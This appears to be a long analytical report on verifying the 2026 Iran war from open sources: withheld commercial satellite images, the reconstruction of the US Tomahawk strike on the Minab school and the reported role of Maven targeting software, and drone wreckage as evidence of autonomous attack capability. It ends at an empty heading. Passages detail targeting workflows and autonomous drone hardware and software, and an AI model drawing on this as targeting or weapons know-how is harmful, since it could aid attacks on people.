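The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs expect the plan could give officials more control over what those companies sell to other customers.

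Earlier governments found other ways to limit access. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could take sharp pictures of the country. The Pentagon bought all of its available imaging time over Afghanistan. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* recounts that the satellite's owner had given newspapers pictures of the ruined World Trade Center only weeks before.

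In 2023, Planet and Maxar chose to delay or limit their images of Gaza. Semafor's *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* reported that images Planet took on 1 November reached two American newspapers on 3 November, and that the European company Airbus had shared none of Gaza. In 2024, Ukraine signed an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory because it feared that Russia would use them. In 2025, the Trump administration paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine and temporarily cut off the Ukrainian army's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought.

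Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were business as usual, except that this time the public knew about them. CJR calls their scope and duration unprecedented. Both descriptions seem right, because the government applied a familiar kind of influence to a much larger area and for much longer.

### The case for withholding images

Iran has hit American bases repeatedly and accurately. Over the summer, a ballistic missile strike on an air base in Jordan killed three American service members and destroyed more than a dozen accommodation buildings, Bellingcat's Sebastian Vandermeersch says in The World's *How Google Maps leaves US service members exposed* (2026). Someone planning such a strike needs to know which buildings have people in them, and afterward wants to know what is still standing.

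Vandermeersch's investigation found that Google Maps labelled the headquarters of some bases and the places where pilots slept, and that soldiers had added photographs and reviews. Military experts told Bellingcat that such details help an enemy work out where people will be at a given hour. Recent satellite images would also show which aircraft had arrived, where the air defences stood and whether the last missile had hit.

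In September 2024, Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought TEE-01B, a Chinese-built satellite already in orbit, and later used it to monitor American bases, including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Business Today attributes this to leaked Iranian military documents obtained by the Financial Times. The images cover sites before and after attacks in March 2026. TEE-01B came from the fleet of Chang Guang, which has also trained an AI model to identify aircraft, warships and military installations. Nobody has established whether Iran's images went through that model. On 8 May, the State Department sanctioned Chang Guang and three other entities for supplying satellite images that enabled Iranian strikes. China's foreign ministry denies the link.

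An American company that released similar pictures within hours would have given Iran another source of images and a way to check its own. Releasing them only to trustworthy customers wouldn't have kept them from Iran, which can see anything a newspaper prints. The case for delaying release is strong for the first days after an attack.

The security argument for withholding images gets weaker as the images age. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, welcomed Planet's openness about its policy and agreed that adversaries shouldn't get commercial images for targeting. But he told CJR that a two-week delay already solves that problem, and guessed that embarrassment about what the images had revealed was driving the indefinite hold. Lair's point about timing is convincing for aircraft, ships and mobile launchers, since most of them will have moved within two weeks,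 though a dormitory or a radar station won't have. But Iran could find a long-standing dormitory in prewar images, so withholding newer ones mainly protects information about damage, repairs and recent construction.

Iran also has other suppliers. CJR found no evidence that Iran's forces had used images from any American company. News reports have described Iran getting targeting data from Russia and images from China, and SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) covered Russia's role again in September. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling images of certain places, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered them. TEE-01B therefore supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that satellite images help Iran attack bases and that Iran can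 get them whatever Planet does.

The area the restrictions cover is another difficulty. Abdel-Ghani (2026) reports in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that they include places where the United States has no official military presence. Protecting an ally might explain the limits on Gaza and southern Lebanon, where Israeli forces operate, and Vantor's policy mentions allied forces. But Iran is unlikely to use a picture of a Lebanese village to hit an American base, while people trying to establish who destroyed the village badly need that picture.

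### How investigators worked around the gaps

Investigators first looked for other sellers. They bought images from European, South American and Asian satellites through resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for one sharp image, so a magazine can afford images for a single article but not for daily monitoring of a country.

Free European images were good enough to answer some questions, particularly about large objects. Al Jazeera's *التصعيد مع إيران يغير ملامح مطار بن غوريون* compared three Sentinel-2 images of Ben Gurion airport near Tel Aviv, where American tanker aircraft occupied much of the parking space. Rows of aircraft filled the eastern aprons on 28 June. There were fewer by 8 July, but the aprons were full again by 13 July. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show how much of southern Lebanon's towns Israel had destroyed,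 and Reuters used them to identify a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island.

Other investigators combined sources that were weak on their own. To reconstruct Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran, Chris Osieck and colleagues used weather and environmental satellite data to model smoke plumes and wind, then matched them with geolocated videos. The oil fire they studied was visible from far away, but a burnt drilling rig would give them much less evidence.

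The Washington Post's count of 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment hit at 15 American sites depended on satellite images published by the enemy, Iran. They showed more than a hundred strikes that Iran called successful. The reporters compared these with older Planet images and coarser European ones. A sharp older image can confirm that the buildings and roads in the Iranian picture are in the right places, and a newer European image can show whether something changed there afterwards. The comparison also helped the reporters identify damage to several radar systems that warn of incoming attacks.

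The total is probably an undercount, because Iran chose which pictures to publish and the reporters had no recent Planet images to check for later damage that Iran had left out. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have allowed a more precise analysis and full confidence that the pictures were genuine.

None of these substitutes fully replaces sharp daily images. Abdel-Ghani notes that the restrictions make it harder to identify what kind of building a strike destroyed and which weapon was used. An investigator needs both to recognise a targeting mistake. Logan Williams of Bellingcat had used Planet's frequent coverage to follow ships that smuggle stolen grain and often hide or falsify their positions. Emily Tripp, director of Airwars, worries that people in power have come to expect expensive satellite images before they believe an account of harm.

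One proposed solution is a satellite outside the defence market. Common Space, a non-profit co-founded by former Maxar project manager Bill Greer, wants to build one for humanitarian and journalistic use. It still has to raise the money, and it needs to operate from a country outside American control.

### Faked and misleading images

Missing images also make forgeries harder to expose, because the best test of a suspicious picture is a genuine one of the same place from about the same time. *לא רק טילים ומטוסים* (וולמן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes AI-manipulated satellite images and decoy targets as part of the deception in the Iran war. Henk van Ess used Google Earth to show that anyone can now make a manipulated satellite image without special skill.

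Investigators can detect a government's misleading satellite images by comparing them with commercial ones. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers around the time Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down. Bellingcat compared them with dated commercial images of the same places and found that patches of vegetation in the Russian pictures had already disappeared by the dates the ministry gave, so the pictures had to be older. Outsiders can make this kind of comparison without special software, provided they can search an archive of dated images.

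A genuine image can mislead too. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. A forensic check of the file would find nothing wrong, because the satellite did photograph the painted runway. An analyst would have to notice that the bombers cast no shadows or never moved from week to week. Checking for movement takes more than one image, and a company may choose to release only one.

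## Open-source investigation of a single strike: the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once belonged to the base. President Trump blamed Iran. Iran had cut off the internet, and by 9 March no independent organisation had reached the site. Reporters and volunteers worked out what had happened from posted videos, satellite images and photographs of metal debris.

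### Finding the school

On 2 March, an investigative journalist described the first steps in New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026). Within hours of the strike, a video was circulating on Telegram that showed a crowd outside a smoking, partly collapsed building. The journalist first checked whether the footage was old by running screenshots through Google, Bing and Yandex reverse image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture. The searches found nothing from before 28 February.

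The next step was geolocation, which means working out where a video was shot by matching what it shows to maps or satellite images. A source had said that the school was beside a naval base on Resalat Boulevard, so the journalist spent about half an hour searching that street on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for a building whose outline and large trees matched the footage. Somebody then posted a match on Telegram that paired the trees, kerb pattern and building with a satellite image, and the journalist used it to confirm the exact location.

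Chris Osieck and another researcher, Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates. The article calls the three matches independent, which is a slight overstatement, as the journalist had seen a posted answer before finishing. This hardly matters here because anyone can repeat the comparison, and a tree or wall in the wrong place would soon reveal a wrong match. By 2 March the location was about as certain as this method can make it.

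False explanations spread just as fast. Accounts that support restoring Iran's monarchy posted a picture of what they called a failed Iranian rocket launch from the base. Another researcher traced the picture, which showed snow-capped mountains that Minab doesn't have, to Zanjan, about 800 miles away. A day later, similar accounts shared a screenshot in which the Guards supposedly confessed. The screenshot came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. Disproving both claims didn't establish who had fired. New Lines Magazine left that question open because nobody yet had footage of the impact or pictures of fragments.

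### A likely attacker

Sharp satellite images of the compound came out in the first week, before Planet began withholding its images of the region. The Bosnian news site Haber.ba summarised the BBC's analysis of them in *Iranska škola u kojoj su ubijena djeca namjerno gađana više puta*. Analysts found deep craters in at least five structures, which the weapons specialist N. R. Jenzen-Jones took as a sign of several almost simultaneous strikes. Others thought that damage on the school's ground floor suggested a munition built to penetrate before exploding. They ruled out a stray Iranian air-defence missile because its warhead is too small to do so much damage.

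The images don't support the claim in the Bosnian article's headline that the strike on the school was deliberate. A missile that lands precisely on a building leaves the same crater whether the people who aimed it thought the building was a school or a barracks.

The New York Times concluded on 5 March that American forces had probably carried out the strike, and CNN reached a similar conclusion a day later. Global News' *Iran school explosion independent investigation points to U.S. strikes*, an Associated Press report from 9 March, sets out the circumstantial evidence available at this stage. The US military was concentrating on naval targets and had acknowledged strikes in the province, including one near the school. Israel denied responsibility and had reported no strikes south of Isfahan, which is 800 kilometres from the school. The Pentagon had also opened a formal assessment, which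 under its instructions happens only after an initial finding that American forces may be to blame. An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that the strike was likely American.

### Identifying the missile

On 8 March Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building in the compound. Bellingcat was the first group to analyse it. Its head of research, Carlos Gonzales, explained the method in the PolitiFact fact-check *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026). His team compared trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images, one by one, and confirmed that the camera pointed towards the school. They used shadows to check the time of day. They also looked for signs of alteration or AI generation and found none.

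NPR, the American public radio network, repeated the work. In *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, its reporter Brumfiel (2026) traced the camera to a housing development under construction across the street and matched the sign at the entrance of a clinic inside the compound. Brumfiel added that AI-generated war videos typically lack correct details of an obscure place. That argument is reasonable but will weaken as the generators improve. A second view of the same event is a better test, because faking two consistent angles is harder than faking one. Iran's foreign ministry released footage of the same impact from a different position later that month, though both videos came from Iranian sources with the same interest.

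Bellingcat's Trevor Ball identified the weapon as a Tomahawk. Arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the picture quality made a precise identification difficult, but that the missile looked consistent with a Tomahawk and not with any known Iranian cruise missile. Japan, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands also have Tomahawks, but none of them was fighting in this war. US Central Command had published a photograph of the destroyer USS Spruance, which was within range of Minab, firing a Tomahawk on 28 February. Trump responded that other countries, including Iran, had Tomahawks, but offered no evidence.

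The building in the Mehr video was probably the clinic, and smoke was already rising from the direction of the school when the missile came down. So on 8 March investigators could be nearly certain that an American missile had hit the compound, but they were less certain about the school. Gonzales said only that it was "likely" struck in the same attack.

Missile fragments provided limited further evidence. On 9 March the New York Times analysed photographs, published by Iran's state broadcaster, of missile parts near the ruined school. Reporters compared them with the archive of the Open Source Munitions Portal, a database of weapon fragments from conflict zones. According to the portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* (2026), a circuit board and a part made by Globe Motors matched pieces of Tomahawks photographed in Yemen. The newspaper also matched a contract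 number on one fragment to a Pentagon contract for Tomahawks.

The parts were certainly from a Tomahawk, but nobody outside Iran could confirm where they had been found. At least one Tomahawk had landed elsewhere in the same compound, and Iranian officials could have moved its wreckage a short distance. The fragments therefore strengthened the case that American missiles had hit the site, but were weaker evidence of which missile had hit the school.

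The US military's own preliminary inquiry closed most of the gap. On 11 March the New York Times reported that the inquiry had found the United States responsible. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described the cause as a "targeting error". NPR later confirmed the preliminary finding.

### Timing the strikes by shadows

Later in March, Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos, which Bellingcat examined in *Two Waves of Bombing*. One was filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, most likely from an electrical substation. It shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds, with the fourth explosion in the area of the school. A Guards building about 100 metres from the school was also damaged that day, so Bellingcat couldn't tell which of the two that missile had hit. The other video, annotated by an editor, shows three Tomahawks hitting the clinic and two buildings on the base, but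 the school is outside the frame. One of these three impacts also appears in the Mehr clip.

The explosions in the two videos didn't line up, so Bellingcat used shadows to find out whether they belonged to one attack or two. The direction of a shadow depends on the latitude, the date and the time. If *H* is the angle the sun has moved since it was due south (15 degrees an hour, negative in the morning), *φ* is the latitude and *δ* is the sun's height above or below the equator on that date, the shadow's angle *A* east of north is given by

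$$\tan A = \frac{\sin H}{\cos H \sin\varphi - \tan\delta \cos\varphi}$$

Investigators normally use a website such as SunCalc for this calculation. For Minab on 28 February, the latitude *φ* is about 27 degrees, the solar declination *δ* is about −8 degrees and the sun is due south at about 11:54. A shadow points 33 degrees west of north at 10:30, 10 degrees west at 11:30, 37 degrees east at 13:30 and 53 degrees east at 14:30. Misjudging a shadow's direction by five degrees changes the estimated time by 13 to 19 minutes, so the estimate should be given as a range.

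Bellingcat put the substation video between 10:30 and 11:30 and the Mehr clip between 13:30 and 14:30. It claimed a gap of at least an hour, although these ranges are at least two hours apart. An analyst would have to misread a shadow by nearly 50 degrees to confuse 11:30 with 13:30, so the conclusion that there were two waves is more reliable than either of the estimated times. Shadows in a Telegram video of the smouldering school matched the morning, so the school was hit in the first wave. The first reports on social media, just after 11:30, also fit this.

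When NPR first analysed the Mehr clip, the clinic seemed to have been hit shortly after the school. The new timing means that American forces fired on the compound again after the school had been burning for a couple of hours. It is not known whether anyone at Central Command had seen the morning's damage by then.

Shadow analysis has a margin of a quarter of an hour, so it can't separate explosions that came seconds or minutes apart, as witnesses described. TRT World's *Footage shows US missile hitting near Iranian elementary school* cites survivors who described a second explosion, soon after the first, that struck people who had taken shelter. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the journalist Jeremy Scahill recounts what a preschool teacher told Drop Site News. The teacher said that one blast shattered the windows, another quickly followed, and the school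 was in flames when she led the children outside. The figure of two missiles comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

Bellingcat also noted some transposed frames in the annotated video and asked Iran's foreign ministry whether a longer version of the substation video existed. The ministry didn't reply.

### Dating the walls on old images

Several newsrooms searched archived satellite images to find out when the building had stopped being part of the base. As with damage, they could date a new wall only to the interval between two images. The images, local press reports and construction firms' posts together give this history of the site.

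| Date | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Guards fly a drone from an airfield opposite the compound, in a video of an exercise |
| 2013 | The later school building is still part of the base |
| 2013–2016 | A wall goes up between the building and the base |
| By 2017 | The school's walls and separate entrances appear complete |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible |
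| 2023–2024 | Another wall separates the clinic from the base |
| 2024 | The airstrip disappears and housing replaces it |
| 2025 | The head of the Guards opens the clinic |

By 10 March this history had made it plausible that the school and clinic were hit because of outdated targeting information, which Lewis told NPR might have been the cause. A few days earlier, a former US Air Force official had suggested misidentification. Both were informed guesses. The change of use had been visible in satellite images for about eight years, but the images couldn't show which ones American planners had looked at.

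The history also makes it harder to claim that the whole compound was civilian. Local officials told NBC News that the base had been abandoned for more than a decade, but NPR couldn't verify this, and the clinic's opening suggests the Guards still had ties to the place.

### Naming the dead

Iran's Red Crescent reported 108 dead on the day of the strike and 153 a day later. In March, Iranian state media gave totals between 165 and 180, and many foreign reports used a figure of about 175. None of these figures came with a list that outsiders could check.

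Airwars spent months compiling a list of those killed from open sources. The Associated Press used it in a reconstruction of the strike published on 1 July, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). According to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (Airwars, 2026), the group established the names of 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 members of staff and five parents who each lost at least one child in the attack. Airwars put the total death toll at between 157 and 168 and the number of injured at between 95 and 111.

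A list of names takes longer to compile than an official total, but each entry can be checked, so the list gives a firm minimum. Drop Site's separate interviews with teachers, parents and rescuers produced a very similar count in the autumn of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The early figure of 175 was probably too high. The names also show that the building was a working school, with more than a hundred pupils and 26 staff inside on a Saturday morning, although an American official had told the Wall Street Journal in March of indications that the Guards had used it as a headquarters.

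### What the Pentagon's inquiry reportedly found

The first detailed account of what happened inside the U.S. military came in September, when Bloomberg interviewed officials who had taken part in the Pentagon's investigation. The Los Angeles Times carried the article as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials spoke anonymously and said there were limits on what they could share. Nobody outside the government has been able to read the investigation's report, so their account can't be checked against it. Some of them may also have had reasons to emphasise one failure over another.

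They described many small failures. The military had listed the site as a Guards facility years earlier. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that it had changed and logged the changes, but in a system not connected to the main database used to develop targets. Bloomberg had first reported this note in June. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the June report and describes the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times and never corrected its entry.

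According to the full headline of that summary, the 2019 note described the site as a school. Bloomberg's wording is more limited. The difference matters because a note that a building had become a school should have taken it off the target list at once, while a note about new walls would have required someone to follow it up.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake either. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had its own walls and entrances, and its painted playground had been visible for at least a year. If the figure is right, the imagery already showed a school, and somebody must have failed to recognise it or looked only at the label in the database.

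In late February the administration wanted the first attack to be overwhelming, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they served the operation. This time they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. The uncorrected Minab entry went into Maven with the other candidates and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials didn't say whether a person or the software had moved it up the list.

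The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. This kind of overtrust is less familiar than accepting a wrong label. The staff were apparently reassured when no warning appeared, but software gives no warning of a problem it doesn't check for.

Nobody from the civilian-harm teams, which Hegseth had cut heavily, reviewed the site, though the officials weren't sure a review would have caught the error. Military doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it inconceivable that a commander would skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it isn't known whether Central Command did it for Minab.

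### Software, data or people

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data it puts into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

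After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The addition fits the company's defence because it suggests that Maven had no equivalent check in February, in which case the software did not malfunction by failing to perform one. It also fits the officials' complaint, because if some staff believed the check existed, either the training or the design of the tool had allowed them to believe it.

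Six months before Bloomberg's report, the news site Semafor published a much simpler explanation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They blamed the analysts who build target lists. They said Minab was a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades, while the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike. Anything odd would have gone to computer-vision software for comparison with older images, but nobody could say whether that had happened.

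Much of this describes how the process normally works, so it is weaker evidence about this strike than testimony from people who investigated it. The sources also argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, because a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. The claim about the search is convincing, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But nobody has published a test of how reliably an image model would have recognised a small Iranian school beside a naval base.

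The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, people left a wrong entry in a database and other people failed to question it. The officials Bloomberg cites add that the second group trusted software to check the entry, and that the software had helped shorten the time people had to check it themselves. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first headed Project Maven, appears in coverage of both accounts. He warned Semafor about relying too much on machine outputs, and later said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

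### How officials responded

On 7 March, Trump told reporters that Iran had hit the school with its own inaccurate munitions. Hegseth, standing beside him, said the United States was investigating but that only Iran targets civilians. At a press conference on 10 March, after the Tomahawk video and the fragments had become public, Hegseth said, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen."

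Hegseth was wrong about the main question that week. Outsiders had already identified the missile correctly, and news of the military's preliminary finding confirmed it the next day. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff had known within hours of the strike. His remark is easier to defend as a statement about causes, because no posted video could have revealed the 2019 note, but in that case it would have been a reason to publish the inquiry.

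More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March, asking how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised Congress transparency. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed its intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News on 14 July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

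In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. It called the school clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and the mission's report isn't binding. The mission said American commanders were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, but it didn't accuse them of wanting to kill children, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

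The mission also said, unlike the other accounts, that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and hadn't properly verified it. This could be true alongside the database error, since an old label might have made a new tip seem credible. But a tip about a commander suggests that somebody had a recent reason to choose the building, rather than that it was a forgotten entry on a long list.

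Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) goes further and argues that the school was a separate target, citing the precision of the weapons. Their precision shows that the missiles probably landed where somebody aimed them, but not what that person believed was there. A mistaken belief would also not settle whether the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) maintains that the findings show a violation of the laws of war rather than a blameless error, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target.

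The Pentagon had still not published its report by early December. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. By mid-October Hegseth's advisers had told staff they meant to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth again on 8 October. The House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate draft has similar language. Negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* shows. The House deadline is weak because the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing, and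 the 30 days don't start until it says the work is complete.

### The question of AI

Outsiders established whose missile it was and what it hit, with some late help from leaks about the military's finding. They made no comparable progress on AI's role, if any, and more footage wouldn't have helped, because several different errors could have led to the same strike. A planner could have picked the site from an old list by hand. Maven could have ranked an outdated entry highly because it matched the aim of crippling the Guards' navy. An image model could have examined a recent picture and missed the playground, or no model may have examined one at all.

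Reports about AI in the wider campaign don't establish that it suggested the school as a target. The Decoder repeats earlier reporting that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but even if that is accurate, the school may not have been among them. Semafor's sources said that fixed sites like Minab came from lists that people had drawn up long before.

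Central Command should have most of the records that could distinguish these possibilities, such as the edit history of the target entry and the warnings that Maven displayed to reviewers. But investigators would have to ask the staff to learn of their belief that Maven would warn them about stale intelligence, because a warning that never appeared leaves no entry in a log.

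## Weapon wreckage and combat footage as evidence of autonomy

At Minab, a few pieces of metal helped identify the missile. A drone that comes down mostly intact can provide much more evidence, including its camera, its computer and sometimes the computer's files. Investigators use these to judge whether the drone could have found and attacked a target without a pilot.

It is harder to establish which mode a drone was in when it attacked than what it was capable of, because many drones can fly with or without a pilot. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that a loitering munition, which circles over an area before diving onto a target, may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that AI carries out. Neither capability nor mode shows whether anything went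 wrong. A drone can hit the intended target or the wrong one, such as a drilling rig, whether it chose the target itself or was carefully piloted.

### What investigators look for

To attack without a pilot, a drone needs a camera, a processor fast enough to analyse video in flight and software that uses the analysis to steer. Investigators look for these, and also for anything a pilot could have used to control the drone, such as an antenna, a mobile-phone modem or a spool of optical fibre. If the drone's memory survived and is unencrypted, they can copy it and may find photographs of the ground along the route, or an image-recognition model with its list of object types.

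Parts missing from a wreck can be evidence against a manufacturer's claims of autonomy. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted its large Orion drone since 2021 as a step towards autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found many ordinary American components but no sign of the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. CSIS concluded that the Orion is in practice a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated help. The wrecks can't disprove everything Kronshtadt advertised, though, since some of the AI was supposed to run at the operator's workstation.

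Electronics that could support AI are weaker evidence of autonomy. CSIS also counted 705 processors, memory units and sensors relevant to AI in recovered Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from American companies. But almost any modern drone contains memory and sensors, so the count helps identify Russia's suppliers but is very little help in estimating how many of its drones could attack autonomously.

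### The V2U

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the components of the V2U, a small winged Russian drone used mainly in the Sumy region. The attack version carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. Its computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact commercial module for running AI on video, mounted on a Chinese board. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) also lists a Sony light sensor, a rangefinder and a solid-state drive. The agency said the V2U could select targets by itself, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*.

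The parts are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. The same camera and computer can navigate by comparing the ground below with photographs loaded before take-off, which helps when jamming blocks satellite navigation. The agency assumed the V2U did this. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* accepts that the hardware could also detect and attack Ukrainian forces if the developers had trained the models well, but cautions that the agency's assessment probably involves a lot of nuance.

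The drone also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a pilot could have watched its video and steered it over the Ukrainian phone network. The V2U that the agency described could therefore probably fly either autonomously or under a pilot's control, and its parts couldn't show which the Russians had used on a given flight.

CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. This is the best published hardware evidence of autonomy, because it compares the same type of drone over several months. Without a link, a pilot could not have steered the later drones, but someone could still have chosen a fixed target before launch, so that the drone only had to navigate to it.

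Recovered software can help show whether a drone was built to recognise targets or only to navigate. According to CSIS, the V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely available model that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them. The Insider reports that researchers examined unencrypted data on a module from Russian drones and found pictures of terrain, along with code listing the categories of objects the system had been trained to recognise and attack, which it would not need for navigation alone.

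The accounts don't fully agree on what the model does. CSIS describes the V2U as recognising vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification" (identifying what kind of thing an object is). That is hard to reconcile with a YOLO model, which usually labels the objects it detects, or with a list of target categories. The difference matters to anyone on the ground because a drone that attacks any conspicuous moving shape will make different mistakes from one that has learned to look for military lorries.

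| Find | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor and camera | The drone could analyse video in flight | Whether it used this to navigate, to track or to choose a target |
| Stored terrain photographs | It could navigate without satellite signals | Who chose the target |
| Model with a list of target types | It could search for objects of those types | Whether the search was switched on during a given flight |
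| Modem or control antenna | A pilot could have steered it | Whether anyone did |
| No modem, antenna or fibre | Nobody steered it in flight | Whether someone fixed the target before launch |

CSIS also relies on the drones' behaviour. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then made coordinated attacks. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the drones. But the V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems, so pilots might have redirected the seven by phone network. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but says it can't confirm this.

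A drone that hits its target usually destroys itself, so investigators can closely examine mostly those that jamming, gunfire or a fault brought down. To draw conclusions about a strike from a recovered drone, they have to assume that the exploded one had the same parts and settings. That is a large assumption for a design whose modem was removed within a few months.

### The same computer in other drones

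Ukrainian specialists found the same Nvidia module, together with an infrared camera, in a new MS-series Shahed-136 attack drone that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025. Khrystoforov (2025) relays the intelligence agency's findings in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*. Aeronaut explains that the module compares the camera's view with preloaded models, either to guide the final approach or to select a target automatically. These are very different degrees of autonomy, but both would use the same parts. A radio specialist quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* thought airborne relays could let an operator guide such a drone from even farther away.

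The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, normally uses a much simpler kind of AI. A pilot marks a target on the screen, and the onboard software follows that contrasting, moving patch of the image until impact, even if jamming cuts the link. The software can't identify the patch as a tank or a bus. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version has basic AI functions like this, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) similarly found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

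A Russian Molniya drone recovered in 2026 after striking a Ukrainian facility carried a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Ukraine believes that navigation and targeting may now both run without humans. The missing antenna makes a radio pilot unlikely, which supports the claim about navigation. It is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting, because a facility doesn't move and someone could have loaded pictures of it before launch, much as planners have long programmed cruise missiles to hit a chosen building.

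### The Kargu-2 in Libya

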